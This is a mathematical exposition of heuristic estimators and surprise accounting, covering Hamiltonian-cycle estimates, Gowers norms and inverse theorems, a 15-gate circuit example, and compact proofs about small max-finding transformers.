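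Two graphs with vertices A, B, C and D each have six Hamiltonian cycles. In the even graph, every edge has weight 2, except that A→C and A→D have weight 4, and C→B and D→B have weight 1. The outgoing weights from A, B, C and D average 10/3, 2, 5/3 and 5/3, so S_out = 6 × 500/27 ≈ 111.1. In the heavy-tailed graph, A→B has weight 100 and the other eleven edges have weight 1.

| Estimate | Even graph | Heavy-tailed graph |
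|---|---|---|
| S₀ | 132.2 | 43,926 |
| S_out | 111.1 | 204 |
| S_in | 113.8 | 204 |
| S_in × S_out/S₀ | 95.6 | 0.95 |
| Corrected for repeated edges | 104.8 | 204 |
| True total | 96 | 204 |

In the even graph, the combined estimate is much closer to the truth than either S_in or S_out. In the heavy-tailed graph, S_in and S_out are both exactly right, but the combined estimate is too low by a factor of 215.

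The random draws can pick the same edge more than once. A→B has 90 per cent of the total weight, so four draws almost always repeat it. A repeated edge leaves the same vertex twice and enters the same vertex twice, so it violates both requirements. Each requirement holds with probability about 1 in 2,300. If the requirements were independent, both would hold with probability 1 in 5.3 million, but the true probability is about 1 in 21,000. Christiano and colleagues saw the same failure with power-law weights, where the combined estimate was much worse than even S₀.

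Their correction presumes that the requirements are independent *given* that no edge repeats, which is an instance of Tao's advanced heuristic. Then

P(both) ≈ P(leave once) × P(enter once)/P(no repeats).

With equal weights, four draws from twelve edges have no repeats 57.3 per cent of the time. In the heavy-tailed graph, this falls to 0.27 per cent. The corrected estimate is therefore higher by a factor of 215, the ratio of these probabilities, which brings it to 204. Christiano and colleagues approximate the probability of no repeats by presuming independence again, which would give 168 here. In the text they mistakenly multiply by this probability, although they divide by it in their derivation.

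In the even graph, the correction makes the estimate worse. In their tests, the corrected estimate was typically much better than S_in or S_out.

### Linearity and proofs are not enough

In that example, someone had to notice how the two arguments were related. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, looked for a general procedure for Boolean circuits that meets two of the conditions, linearity and respect for proofs. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, describe his algorithm, which lists the constraints these conditions place on the estimates and then finds estimates that satisfy them by linear programming, a standard method for handling linear inequalities. Both conditions can therefore be met together, but the algorithm's estimates change when someone adds an uninformative argument.

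The two conditions also permit many unreasonable estimates. If two unrelated bits A and B are each estimated to be 1 with probability 1/2, the conditions allow any estimate from 0 to 1/2 for the probability that both are 1. The presumption of independence gives 1/4, but no formal statement of it covers every case.

### An estimator should not be able to predict its own errors

In 2024 Christiano and colleagues therefore looked for a further formal condition, starting from the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of the whole numbers from 101 to 120. Since there is no reason to favour any value, each digit has an expected value of 4.5, and the default estimate is 90. Calculating the digit for √101 gives 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5, and the digit for √102 is 4, which lowers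 it back to 90. After all twenty calculations, the estimate equals the true sum, 78.

The estimator should not be able to tell in advance which way these changes will go. If it expected an argument to raise its estimate to 92, it should have raised the estimate already. The formal condition is called iterated estimation:

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′),

where Π is a set of arguments and Π′ is any part of it. The inner estimate uses all of Π. The outer G has seen only Π′ and must guess what the inner estimate will be. Its guess should equal its current estimate of Y. A new argument may still move the estimate away from the truth, as with the three signs, but the estimator cannot foresee this.

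A related condition, error orthogonality, requires that

G((Y − G(Y | Π)) × G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0

for any quantity X and any parts Π₁ and Π₂ of Π. It means that no estimate based on arguments in Π should help to predict the error that remains after using all of Π. If one did, the estimator could have used it to improve its estimate of Y.

Both conditions imitate laws of probability that have a geometric meaning. Random quantities can be treated as vectors, with two of them perpendicular if the average of their product is zero. The best estimate of Y from some information, in mean squared error, is the perpendicular projection of Y onto the set of all quantities that the information determines. The error is then perpendicular to everything in that set, which corresponds to error orthogonality. Projecting onto a larger set and then onto a smaller one inside it gives the same result as projecting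 directly onto the smaller one, which corresponds to iterated estimation.

For example, if the twenty digits are independent and uniform, the default estimate of 90 has a mean squared error of 165. Learning the digit for √101 removes 8.25 of this and leaves 156.75. The two parts add up to 165 because the correction and the remaining error are perpendicular, as in Pythagoras's theorem.

For a heuristic estimator, Y is a fixed number, so there is no average to take. The outer G has to replace the average, which causes two difficulties. First, an estimator could satisfy iterated estimation by detecting questions about its own later estimates and returning its current one. Christiano and colleagues do not know whether this trick would still work if the estimator also had to be linear and respect proofs. Second, the conditions are hard to use when designing an estimator, because even their simplest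 consequences involve the estimator's own code.

### Accuracy over a distribution

To avoid these self-references, Christiano and colleagues tried replacing the outer G with an average over random problems Y. An estimator f is accurate with respect to a predictor X if

E[(Y − f(Y))X] = 0.

An estimate f is accurate with respect to 1 if it is right on average, and with respect to itself if rescaling it cannot reduce its mean squared error. For example, let Y = 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent standard Gaussians. The estimate 3c₂ meets both conditions, while 6c₂ fails the second because halving it would reduce its error. Neither estimate is accurate with respect to c₁, since adding 2c₁ would improve both.

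Linear regression produces estimators that are accurate with respect to every predictor it combines, because it projects Y onto the set of their weighted sums. It can therefore be used to merge arguments, but Christiano and colleagues found two problems with it.

By Wick's theorem, the average product of four jointly Gaussian variables with mean zero equals a + b + c, where each term is the product of the two covariances from one way of pairing the variables. Suppose the covariances of different variables are independent standard Gaussians, so that a, b and c are uncorrelated and each has a mean square of 1. If one argument gives a + b and another gives b + c, adding the results would count b twice. Regression multiplies each result by 2/3 before adding them, which gives a mean squared error of 1/3, compared with 1 for either argument alone.

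To find the 2/3, we must know how many pairings the arguments share. With more variables, a short argument can describe exponentially many pairings. Christiano and colleagues prove that counting the shared ones is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. In their proof, one argument encodes every assignment to the variables of a 3-SAT formula and the other encodes every way to satisfy its clauses, so the pairings they share correspond to the formula's solutions.

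This rules out an efficient exact merge by regression, unless #P-hard problems have efficient solutions. The paper conjectures that no other exact merge is efficient. One can estimate the overlap by sampling pairings from one argument and checking whether the other includes them, but this can take exponential time when the arguments are nearly identical.

The other problem is that a regression merge can contradict a simple proof. The permanent of a matrix adds up the products from all ways of choosing one entry in each row and column. Christiano and colleagues estimate it from the row sums, from the column sums, and more crudely from the sum of all entries. For 3 × 3 matrices of independent standard Gaussians, the regression merge works out as

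0.87 × (row estimate + column estimate) − 0.30 × crude estimate.

If the matrix has a single 1 and eight zeros, the row and column estimates are both 0 and the merged estimate is −0.0025, even though a matrix without negative entries cannot have a negative permanent.

The counterpart here of the formula used for Hamiltonian cycles is the row estimate times the column estimate, divided by the crude estimate. It is never negative for such matrices, and it gives the correct answer, 0, in this example. However, it is not right on average, even over matrices of zeros and ones. Adjusting it for repeated entries reduces this error but does not eliminate it.

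Christiano and colleagues suggested that the greatest weakness of accuracy may be that the choice of random problems seems arbitrary. They concluded that accuracy could not replace iterated estimation and error orthogonality, and they had no other formal condition they found satisfactory.

### Logical induction and coherent probabilities

Other researchers have studied how to assign probabilities to all the sentences of a formal language at once. Coherent probabilities follow the rules of logic. A statement and its negation have probabilities that add up to 1, and logically equivalent statements have the same probability. In the strictest version, every theorem has probability 1, even those whose proofs are too long to find.

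Logical induction is a way to approach coherence over time by revising probabilities as proofs of mathematical facts arrive. Christiano and colleagues describe a logical inductor as giving a weight to each of many algorithms that assign probabilities, and increasing the weights of those that have predicted well. Its probabilities become logically consistent in the limit of infinite time. It also learns to give high probabilities to some kinds of provable statement well before their proofs arrive.

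These guarantees don't make a logical inductor a heuristic estimator. The Alignment Research Center's *Research update* compares a heuristic estimator to a proof verifier, because it only has to incorporate the arguments it receives. A logical inductor weights prediction methods by their record. Given the heuristic argument for the twin prime conjecture, it would not automatically raise the conjecture's probability. It could learn to give weight to arguments of that kind after many of them succeed.

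In 2022 Christiano and colleagues observed that mathematicians have learned from experience that heuristic arguments often predict well. They suggested that theories of inductive reasoning might help set standards for judging a proposed estimator, but would not supply the estimator itself.

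## Finding the structure behind a failed estimate

In additive combinatorics, which studies sums and evenly spaced patterns in sets of numbers, mathematicians have proved that a badly wrong estimate always has a cause. Neyman believes something similar about computations in general. This wider claim, the no-coincidence principle, remains unproven. Christiano and colleagues state it this way: for every mathematical expression, some heuristic argument can adequately explain the expression to an estimator.

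The quantity being estimated is the number of arithmetic progressions (evenly spaced numbers such as 5, 9, 13) in a set that contains a proportion δ of the available numbers. If each member of a progression were in the set independently, the set would contain a proportion δᵏ of all k-term progressions. If the true proportion is far from δᵏ, the set must correlate with some function from an explicit class.

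### Three terms and Fourier analysis

The simplest setting is F₃ⁿ, the space of lists of n digits from 0 to 2, which we add digit by digit modulo 3. A three-term progression is (x, x + d, x + 2d). We choose x and d at random and ask how often all three points lie in a set A of density δ. Progressions with d = 0 are trivial, but they are a tiny fraction of the total.

For any list r that is not all zeros, the value of r·x = r₁x₁ + … + rₙxₙ modulo 3 divides the space into three equal slices. The Fourier coefficient Â(r) is the average of 1_A(x)ω^(r·x) over all x in the space, where 1_A(x) is 1 if x is in A and 0 if not, and ω = e^(2πi/3). The coefficient is zero if A is equally dense in all three slices. For r = 0, it is δ.

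We can write 1_A as a sum of waves with these coefficients and multiply three copies together. When we average over x and d, every product cancels except those with the same r in all three places. The proportion of progressions in A is therefore

Σ Â(r)³, over all r.

The term for r = 0 is δ³, the independence guess. The squared sizes of all the coefficients add up to δ, so the other terms add up to at most δ times the size of their largest coefficient. If the guess is off by ε, one of those coefficients must therefore have size at least ε/δ. By a lemma in Green's *Finite field models in arithmetic combinatorics*, A then has density at least δ + ε/(2δ) in some slice.

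For example, let A be the hyperplane x₁ = 0, which has density 1/3. A progression lies in A if x and d both have first digit 0, so A contains 1/9 of all progressions instead of 1/27. The only three non-zero coefficients are those for r = (0, 0, …, 0), (1, 0, …, 0) and (2, 0, …, 0). Each equals 1/3 and contributes 1/27 to the sum.

A short list of coefficients is always enough for a good estimate. At most δ/η² of them can have size η or more, and the rest change the proportion of progressions by at most δη. For a set of density δ = 1/3, taking η = 0.01 shows that 3,333 coefficients are enough to estimate the proportion to within 0.0033, however large n is.

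If A has only trivial progressions, the error is nearly δ³, so some coefficient is at least about δ² and A is noticeably denser in one slice. That slice is a copy of F₃ⁿ⁻¹, so we can repeat the argument there. The density rises each time but cannot exceed 1. Green uses this argument, due to Roy Meshulam, to show that A has density at most of order 1/n. Peluse (2023), in *Finite field models in arithmetic combinatorics*, describes a method based on polynomials that gives a stronger bound than this search for structure. It shows that A contains at most on the order of 2.756ⁿ of the 3ⁿ points.

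### Four terms and quadratic structure

Fourier coefficients do not control the number of four-term progressions. Let S be the set of points x in F₅ⁿ (lists of n digits modulo 5) for which x·x = x₁² + … + xₙ² equals 0, and let ω = e^(2πi/5). The function 1_S is one fifth of the sum of ω^(c x·x) over c = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. Green shows in *Montréal Notes on Quadratic Fourier Analysis* that for c ≠ 0 the average of ω^(c x·x + r·x) has size 5^(−n/2) for every r. The density of S is therefore within (4/5)5^(−n/2) of 1/5, and every Fourier coefficient other than the density has size at most (4/5)5^(−n/2).

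For n = 10 this limit is 0.000256. The largest Fourier coefficient of a random set of the same density is typically about 0.0005, so by this measure S looks even more random than a random set. The Fourier argument guarantees that the guess of 1/125 for three-term progressions is accurate.

But for any x and d,

x·x − 3(x+d)·(x+d) + 3(x+2d)·(x+2d) − (x+3d)·(x+3d) = 0.

If the first three terms of a progression are in S, the first three products are 0, so the fourth product must also be 0 and the fourth term is in S too. The proportion of four-term progressions contained in S is therefore about 1/125, the same as for three-term progressions, whereas assuming independence would give 1/625.

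| Set in F₅¹⁰ | Largest Fourier coefficient, r ≠ 0 | Three-term progressions | Four-term progressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, density 1/5 | about 0.0005 | 1/125 | 1/625 |
| x₁ = 0 | 0.2 | 1/25 | 1/25 |
| x·x = 0 | 0.000256 | about 1/125 | about 1/125 |

The excess has the same form as for the hyperplane. If we write each of the four factors as a sum of the functions ω^(c x·x) and multiply out, every product averages to nearly zero except the five in which the four values of c form a multiple of (1, −3, 3, −1). Each of these five contributes (1/5)⁴ = 1/625. The multiple 0 gives the independence guess, and the other four give the correction.

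The same failure occurs for whole numbers. *Finding arithmetic progressions in dense sets of integers* (Peluse, 2025) considers the numbers m for which the fractional part of √2m² is at most 1/1000. This set has density 1/1000 and negligible Fourier coefficients. But if the first three terms of a four-term progression are in the set, the identity puts √2m² for the fourth term within 0.004 of a whole number. The fourth term is then in the set about 30 per cent of the time, instead of the 0.1 per cent expected under independence.

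### Gowers norms

Timothy Gowers introduced a family of norms that also detect this kind of structure. Let f = 1_A − δ, which has average zero.

- The U² norm of f is the fourth root of the average of f(x)f(x+h₁)f(x+h₂)f(x+h₁+h₂) over all x, h₁ and h₂. The four points are the corners of a parallelogram.
- The U³ norm is the eighth root of the corresponding average over the eight corners of a box, which we reach from x by adding any selection of h₁, h₂ and h₃.
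- The Uˢ norm uses s shifts and 2ˢ corners in the same way.

For a random set, the values of f at the corners are nearly unrelated, so these averages are close to zero. Peluse shows that the proportion of k-term progressions in A differs from δᵏ by at most k − 2 times the Uᵏ⁻¹ norm of f. The proof for k = 4 applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality three times. Each application removes one factor and doubles one variable, until only the values of f at the corners of a box remain.

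The fourth power of the U² norm is the sum of the fourth powers of the Fourier coefficients' sizes, so this norm adds no information beyond those coefficients, but the U³ norm does. For complex-valued functions, the U³ norm's definition takes the complex conjugate at every corner of a box that uses an odd number of shifts. For ω^(x·x), the exponents in the product over the corners then combine into a third difference, which is zero for a quadratic. This function therefore has a U³ norm of 1, the highest possible for a function whose values have size at most 1, while its U² norm is only 0.018 for n = 10.

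### Inverse theorems

An inverse theorem identifies what makes a Gowers norm large. If a function f on F₅ⁿ with values between −1 and 1 has a U³ norm of at least ε, then it correlates with ω^q for some quadratic q. The correlation is at least some positive amount that depends on ε but not on n.

Green's proof follows Gowers. For many shifts h, the product f(x)f(x−h) has a large Fourier coefficient at some frequency φ(h). If f were exactly a quadratic phase such as ω^(x·x), φ would be linear. In general we know only that φ(a) + φ(b) = φ(c) + φ(d) for a fixed proportion of the quadruples with a + b = c + d. Two theorems of additive combinatorics then imply that φ(h) equals a linear function Mh + b for a fixed proportion of the shifts h. The matrix M is nearly symmetric, so one can "integrate" the linear function to obtain the quadratic.

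For whole numbers up to N, a function can have a large U³ norm even though its correlation with every quadratic phase tends to zero as N grows. Peluse gives an example that correlates instead with a phase that involves rounding, (n/L)⌊n/L⌋, where L is about √N and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Nilsequences cover both kinds of phase. A nilsequence is the sequence of values that a continuous function takes along a polynomial sequence of points on a nilmanifold, a compact space built from a group such as the 3 × 3 upper triangular matrices with ones on the diagonal.

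Without further limits, every function on the first N numbers would count as a nilsequence, because a sufficiently jagged continuous function can pass through any N values. The theorem therefore limits the dimension and complexity of the space and the steepness of the function. These limits exclude "structure" that merely lists the set, as in the spurious argument about twin primes that assumed agreement with the primes up to 10¹⁰⁰.

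Green, Tao and Ziegler (2010), in *An inverse theorem for the Gowers U^{s+1}[N]-norm*, proved the general result that a function with a large Uˢ⁺¹ norm correlates with a nilsequence of degree s and bounded complexity. The converse also holds, so the norm is large exactly when the function correlates with such a nilsequence. The proof gave no explicit bounds. Freddie Manners obtained the first explicit bounds for every s in 2018, and Leng, Sah and Sawhney (2024), in *Quasipolynomial bounds on the inverse theorem for the Gowers U^{s+1}[N]-norm*, greatly improved them. In the table, C stands for unspecified constants that depend only on s.

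| Proof | Dimension, at most | Correlation, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Green and colleagues | no explicit bound | no explicit bound |
| Manners | (1/ε)^C | exp(−exp((1/ε)^C)) |
| Leng and colleagues | (log 1/ε)^C | exp(−(log 1/ε)^C) |

If C were 2 and ε were 0.1, the newest bound would guarantee a correlation of 1/200. Manners's bound would guarantee only 1 divided by a number with about 10⁴³ digits. The proof by Leng and colleagues closely follows the one from 2010 but uses stronger results about how evenly nilsequences spread over their spaces.

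These bounds also improve Szemerédi's theorem, which states that any set of whole numbers with no k-term progressions has density tending to zero. Such a set again contains far fewer progressions than independence predicts, so it must have structure and be denser on some part of it. For k ≥ 5, the new bound on the density for numbers up to N is of order exp(−(log log N)^c), where c is between 0 and 1 and depends on k. Gowers's earlier bound was of order (log log N)^(−c).

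### Structured, small and pseudorandom parts

An inverse theorem gives one function that correlates with the set, so we apply it repeatedly to find the rest of the structure. In F₅ⁿ, we start from the independence guess, which replaces 1_A with the constant δ. If the remainder has a large U³ norm, the inverse theorem gives a quadratic that correlates with it. We divide the space into cells by the values of the quadratic's linear and purely quadratic parts, replace 1_A with its density in each cell, and check the U³ norm of the new remainder. Each division raises the mean square of the cell densities by at least a fixed amount, and the mean square cannot exceed 1, so the number of steps is bounded independently of n.

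Green refines this procedure into an arithmetic regularity lemma, which splits 1_A into three parts.

- The structured part gives the density of A in each cell, and almost entirely determines the number of four-term progressions.
- The small part has a root mean square of at most ε. It changes the proportion of four-term progressions by at most 4ε, because the other factors in each product are at most 1.
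- The pseudorandom part has a U³ norm that we can make as small as we like compared with the complexity of the cells. It changes the proportion by at most four times this norm.

The small part allows such a strong condition on the pseudorandom part. Without the small part, the remainder's U³ norm is below a fixed threshold, but the cells may be so small that this threshold is too high to be useful.

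We count progressions in the structured part by treating the values of the quadratics along a progression as independent except where algebra links them, as in the identity for x·x. This is accurate if the quadratics and their combinations all have high rank, meaning that none depends on only a few linear functions of x. Green shows how to choose the cells so that the ranks are high. The calculation is Tao's advanced heuristic with a proven error bound.

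### Progressions of primes

Ben Green and Terence Tao used this theory to prove many of the estimates that come from correcting the Cramér model for small primes. In 2010 they reduced the problem to two conjectures that have since been proved, the inverse theorem and the claim that the Möbius function does not correlate with nilsequences. The Möbius function equals the Liouville function, except that it is 0 for numbers with a repeated prime factor.

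Green, Tao and Ziegler (2009), in *An inverse theorem for the Gowers U^4-norm*, obtained the number of five-term arithmetic progressions of primes up to N, with a relative error that tends to zero as N grows. As with twin primes, the heuristic starts from independence and corrects for divisibility by each prime. Five unrelated numbers are all odd with probability 1/32, but the terms of a progression are all odd with probability 1/4, because this only requires an odd first term and an even common difference. Divisibility by 2 therefore multiplies the estimate by 8. The factor for 3 is 27/16, and the factor for 5 is 125/256. Multiplying the factors for all primes shows that there are about 4.15 times as many of these progressions as independence would give. Because this count is a theorem, no further structure in the primes can change it by a fixed percentage for large N.

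The general inverse theorem extends this to all linear patterns of "finite complexity". This condition excludes any pattern in which two of the numbers differ by a fixed amount, such as x and x + 2, so the twin prime estimate remains unproven.

### A version for arbitrary tests

In 2009 Luca Trevisan, Madhur Tulsiani and Salil Vadhan proved a regularity theorem in which any class of tests can replace the quadratics or nilsequences. *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* (2025) describes the theorem as showing that every function, however hard to compute, is indistinguishable from some function of low complexity.

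Suppose g is a function with values between 0 and 1, and we have a class of tests with values between −1 and 1, such as all circuits with at most 1,000 gates. For any ε there is a simple function h such that no test in the class has a correlation above ε with g − h. To construct h, we start with a constant. If some test t still has a correlation above ε with g − h, we add εt to h, then replace any values below 0 with 0 and any above 1 with 1. Each step lowers the mean squared difference between g and h by at least ε². This difference starts at no more than 1, so the process ends within 1/ε² steps. For ε = 0.1, h combines at most 100 of the small circuits.

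The regularity theorem is much easier to prove than an inverse theorem because its proof starts from a test that correlates with the remainder. To prove an inverse theorem, one has to start from a wrong count of progressions and find the function responsible. The regularity theorem does little to explain a function g that is itself a small circuit. If g takes only the values 0 and 1 and the tests include g and its negation, then h must be close to g almost everywhere and may be no simpler than g.

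### Limits of these theorems

Each inverse theorem depends on knowing the right class of structures. Mathematicians took decades to find that class for progressions, partly through work on dynamical systems, but no one has a corresponding class for coincidences in circuits.

The theorems also cover only one kind of statistic, an average over linear patterns, and the relevant structure depends on the pattern. For example, the set S has about the expected number of three-term progressions but five times the expected number of four-term ones. The guarantee becomes very weak for small errors. If C were 2 in the newest bound, a norm of 2⁻¹²⁸ would guarantee a correlation of only about 10⁻³⁴⁰⁰.

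Even when the class is known, finding the right member of it may take a lot of computation. In F₅¹⁰ there are about 10 million linear phases to check but about 10⁴⁵ quadratic ones. A cleverer search need not try every phase, but the inverse theorem by itself only shows that a suitable one exists. Listing every large correlation is not practical either. Green points out that even for the constant function 1, the number of correlated quadratic phases grows without bound as n grows. For n = 10, the function has a correlation of 0.45 with each of the 9,765,624 phases whose matrix has rank one.

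The bounds in the arithmetic regularity lemma are even larger. Green warns that they are necessarily of "tower" type, which means they grow like a stack of powers 2^(2^(2^…)) whose height increases as ε shrinks. A stack of five 2s is already a number with 19,729 digits.

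## Scoring an explanation by the surprise it leaves

A long enough list of an object's features accounts for any fact about it, so a search for structure needs a way to tell a good explanation from a bare list. The extreme case is a proof by exhaustion, which is an explanation but a very bad one. Suppose a circuit takes eight input bits and outputs TRUE for all 256 settings of them. If we presume that each output is an independent coin flip, the fact has probability 2⁻²⁵⁶. The proof has 256 steps, and each of them happens to come out TRUE, so Christiano and colleagues regard the proof as no less surprising than the fact. (For n input bits the paper prints the probability as 2⁻ⁿ, but the argument needs 2^(−2ⁿ).)

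A fact with probability p carries −log₂ p bits of surprise, so a fact with probability 1/8 carries 3 bits. In 2022 Christiano and colleagues suggested scoring an argument π for a statement φ by

log G(φ | π) − |π|,

where |π| is the argument's length in bits. Higher is better. The exhaustive proof raises the probability to 1 but is 256 bits long, so it scores −256. Giving no argument also scores −256. They called this exact form unreasonable, because length is a crude measure of how surprising an argument is. A long argument may consist mostly of routine steps.

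Hilton's 2024 post, ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, reverses the sign, so that lower is better, and replaces length with surprise:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the fact given the explanation.

The first term counts the things that the explanation needs to be true but doesn't itself account for. A consequence of something already counted adds nothing to this term. By this standard, a lookup table is a good enough explanation of a network that has memorised facts, if no other explanation has a lower total.

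Christiano and colleagues think it plausible that every true statement has an argument whose total exceeds the statement's own length by at most a constant, plus an allowance for the length of any opposing arguments. An exhaustive check of a circuit with many inputs would usually exceed this limit, because the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of inputs, while the circuit's description need not grow that fast.

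### A circuit that is always true

Hilton's example has eight inputs and 15 gates, each AND or OR. In the top half, four gates combine the inputs in pairs, two gates combine the four results, and one gate combines the last two. The bottom half has the same shape and uses the same inputs, and a final gate joins the halves. Any wire into a gate may carry a NOT, which swaps TRUE and FALSE.

| Explanation | Bits to state it | Bits of surprise left | Total |
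|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOTs | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of ANDs and ORs | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Specifying the final OR gate takes one bit because Hilton treats AND and OR as equally likely at every gate. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of its four input combinations. Each TRUE output then has log₂(4/3) = 0.415 bits of surprise, and 256 of them have 106.25 bits in total.

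The next pattern relates each wire in the top half to its counterpart in the bottom half. There are 15 pairs, including the two wires into the final gate. In each of the eight pairs that come straight from the inputs, exactly one wire has a NOT. In each of the other seven, either both wires have one or neither does. Each of these 15 facts had an even chance of holding, so together they add 15 bits of surprise.

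The eight pairs from the inputs therefore always carry opposite values, so their correlation is −1. When two such pairs reach counterpart gates of different kinds, the outputs are also opposite, because a AND b is false exactly when (NOT a) OR (NOT b) is true. If the gates are the same kind, their outputs agree for two of the four settings. At this stage the explanation treats the kinds of gate as random, so the correlation halves at each layer and reaches −1/8 at the final gate. The probability that both wires into that gate are FALSE is then (1 − 1/8)/4 = 7/32, so the output is TRUE with probability 25/32. The remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(32/25) = 91.17 bits. Describing the pattern takes 15 bits and removes 15.08 bits of surprise.

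The last pattern is that wherever one half has an AND gate, the other has an OR. This holds for seven pairs of gates and takes seven bits to specify. Together with the earlier patterns, it makes the bottom half exactly the negation of the top half, so one of them is always TRUE and no surprise remains. The large gain depends on the pattern of NOTs, which is almost worthless by itself, so a search that judged patterns one at a time could easily discard it.

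In this example, the best explanation in the table is also a proof. For a circuit that computes a cryptographic hash function, ARC would expect no explanation to do better than treating the output as random.

Hilton argues that nothing is left to find in his circuit. He chose the top half at random, copied and negated it, and joined the two with an OR gate. If an explanation's total matches the amount of selection used to produce the fact, he sees no reason to expect a better explanation. The circuit involves 45 two-way choices, one for each gate and each wire into a gate, and the explanation fixes 23 of them.

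However, the same counting method allows a lower total. The final OR is always TRUE as long as the two halves are never both FALSE, so they need not be exact opposites. Given the pattern of NOTs, it is enough that no two counterpart gates are both AND (or both OR, if an odd number of NOTs follows them). Three of the four possible combinations satisfy this, so each pair adds 0.415 bits instead of 1, and the total falls to 18.9 bits.

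### The choice of reference class

These figures all depend on a reference class, the set of circuits we compare this one to. If XOR gates were as likely as AND and OR, noticing an OR would take log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, and the 23-bit explanation would take 27.7. A reader of the post also objected that one must specify which gate is meant, adding about four bits for a circuit of 15 gates. Hilton replied that the figure of one bit rested on a "somewhat arbitrary choice" to consider only AND and OR.

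The choice affects more than the price of each gate. The starting figure of 256 bits treats the outputs as unrelated coin flips, but about one in 20 circuits in Hilton's class always outputs TRUE. To see this, let p be the probability that two counterpart wires are never both FALSE. For wires from the inputs, p is 1/2. The value after a layer of gates depends on the kinds of gate:

- Two OR gates (probability 1/4) need only one of their two pairs of input wires to have this property, which has probability 2p − p².
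- An AND and an OR (probability 1/2) need both pairs to have it, which has probability p².
- Two AND gates (probability 1/4) can always both be FALSE.

Each layer therefore changes p to p/2 + p²/4. After three layers p is 0.098, and the final gate is OR half the time, which gives 4.9 per cent. Someone who worked this out would find the fact only 4.3 bits surprising, without having examined the circuit. So a low total is weak evidence of understanding unless there are also rules about which arguments count.

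Hilton acknowledged that the arbitrary choice of reference class made it harder to formalize both heuristic explanations and surprise accounting. He wanted to allow explanations that use other classes, combine several, or use "subjective" classes that match no precise prior. He said ARC was preparing a paper on these topics but the core issue remained unresolved. The choice of random problems in ARC's later work on accuracy was arbitrary in the same way.

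Researchers have since proposed ways to count surprise for covariance propagation, and ARC applied surprise accounting to the small trained networks in *AlgZoo*. Neither gives a general rule for choosing the reference class.

### Minimum description length

Another reader asked how the score differs from minimum description length (MDL), a rule that picks the statistical model minimising the bits needed to describe the model plus the bits needed to describe the data with its help. The post compares surprise accounting to the related Bayesian information criterion. For n data points, that criterion is the surprise of the data under the fitted model plus roughly ½ log₂ n bits for each fitted parameter.

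Hilton answered that the basic idea is the same but the problems are different. For the circuit, the data would be the 256 inputs, each paired with the output TRUE. To describe these data briefly, MDL would select a much simpler circuit that ignores its input and always outputs TRUE, or x₁ OR (NOT x₁) if the circuit has to use gates. Surprise accounting instead holds the original circuit fixed and compares explanations of why that circuit always outputs TRUE.

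### Proofs about a network that finds the largest number

Proofs allow a similar comparison for neural networks. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. They then analyzed the weights to prove lower bounds on each network's accuracy.

The networks give each number a weight that grows by a factor of about 3.4 whenever the number increases by 1, then mostly copy the number with the greatest weight. Gross and colleagues built 102 proof strategies, which use this analysis to different degrees.

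| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |

The last column counts the free parameters needed to describe the network's behaviour if the proof's assumptions about structure are correct. Checking every input requires no such assumptions, so the description needs one number for each of 64 outputs on each of 64⁴ inputs, or 2³⁰ in total.

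The architecture lets the cubic proof check far fewer cases. To show that a network is right on a sequence, the proof only has to check related sequences that contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. The number of cases then grows like 64³ instead of 64⁴. The sub-cubic proofs avoid checking all of these cases by grouping the smaller numbers and assuming the worst case within each group. They also bound parts of the network separately, and one version that does so crudely guarantees only 34.9 per cent accuracy. Using the fact that some parts barely vary with one of their inputs raises this to 70.2 per cent for about the same number of operations.

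ARC treats a proof's length and the tightness of its bound as counterparts of the two terms in surprise accounting, which has the advantage of measuring both terms in bits. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) also presents compact proofs as a way to judge the accuracy and simplicity of explanations found by other methods. According to Topos Institute's *Compact Proofs* (2024), an automated search for explanations could optimise such a measure.

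The shorter proofs lose accuracy because they must allow for errors combining in the worst possible way. One part of the network multiplies several matrices, and replacing their product with a simple approximation causes little error. When Gross and colleagues approximated the matrices one by one instead, the worst-case error in the product was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the bound became trivial. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors do not build up.

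A heuristic explanation can presume that they do not, until someone points out a reason why they would. Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, applied this approach to the same kind of network. ARC says the argument roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the errors instead of bounding them. ARC also reports that the estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds, though the estimates come with no guarantee. The comparison is loose because Wu estimates the average probability that the network gives to the correct answer, and only for inputs whose numbers are all different, which are 91 per cent of the inputs when there are four numbers from 0 to 63.

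ARC nevertheless considers guarantees unworkable for large networks in the long term. Its post gives the example of an image network in which one neuron that detects curves feeds another. A proof about the second neuron would have to show that no other neuron cancels the signal from the first. Researchers who study such networks normally assume there is no such neuron unless they find one.

### From a sample to a rare event

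In the circuit example, we already knew that the output was always TRUE. In practice, developers want to know whether a model will ever do something harmful, but have only tested it on a sample. Hilton suggests finding the explanation with the lowest total surprise for what the sample shows, then calculating how likely the harmful behaviour is if that explanation is correct.

The circuit shows how this could work. Suppose we have run it on m different inputs and it output TRUE every time. If we notice only the final OR gate, the total is 1 + 0.415m bits, while the total for the complete explanation in the table is 23 bits for any number of runs. With 50 runs, the OR gate alone has the lower total, at 21.8 bits. From 54 runs onwards, the complete explanation has the lower total, and it implies that the circuit *never* outputs FALSE. The runs alone would be much weaker evidence, because a circuit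 that output FALSE on 5 per cent of inputs would still output TRUE on 54 random inputs in a row about 6 per cent of the time.

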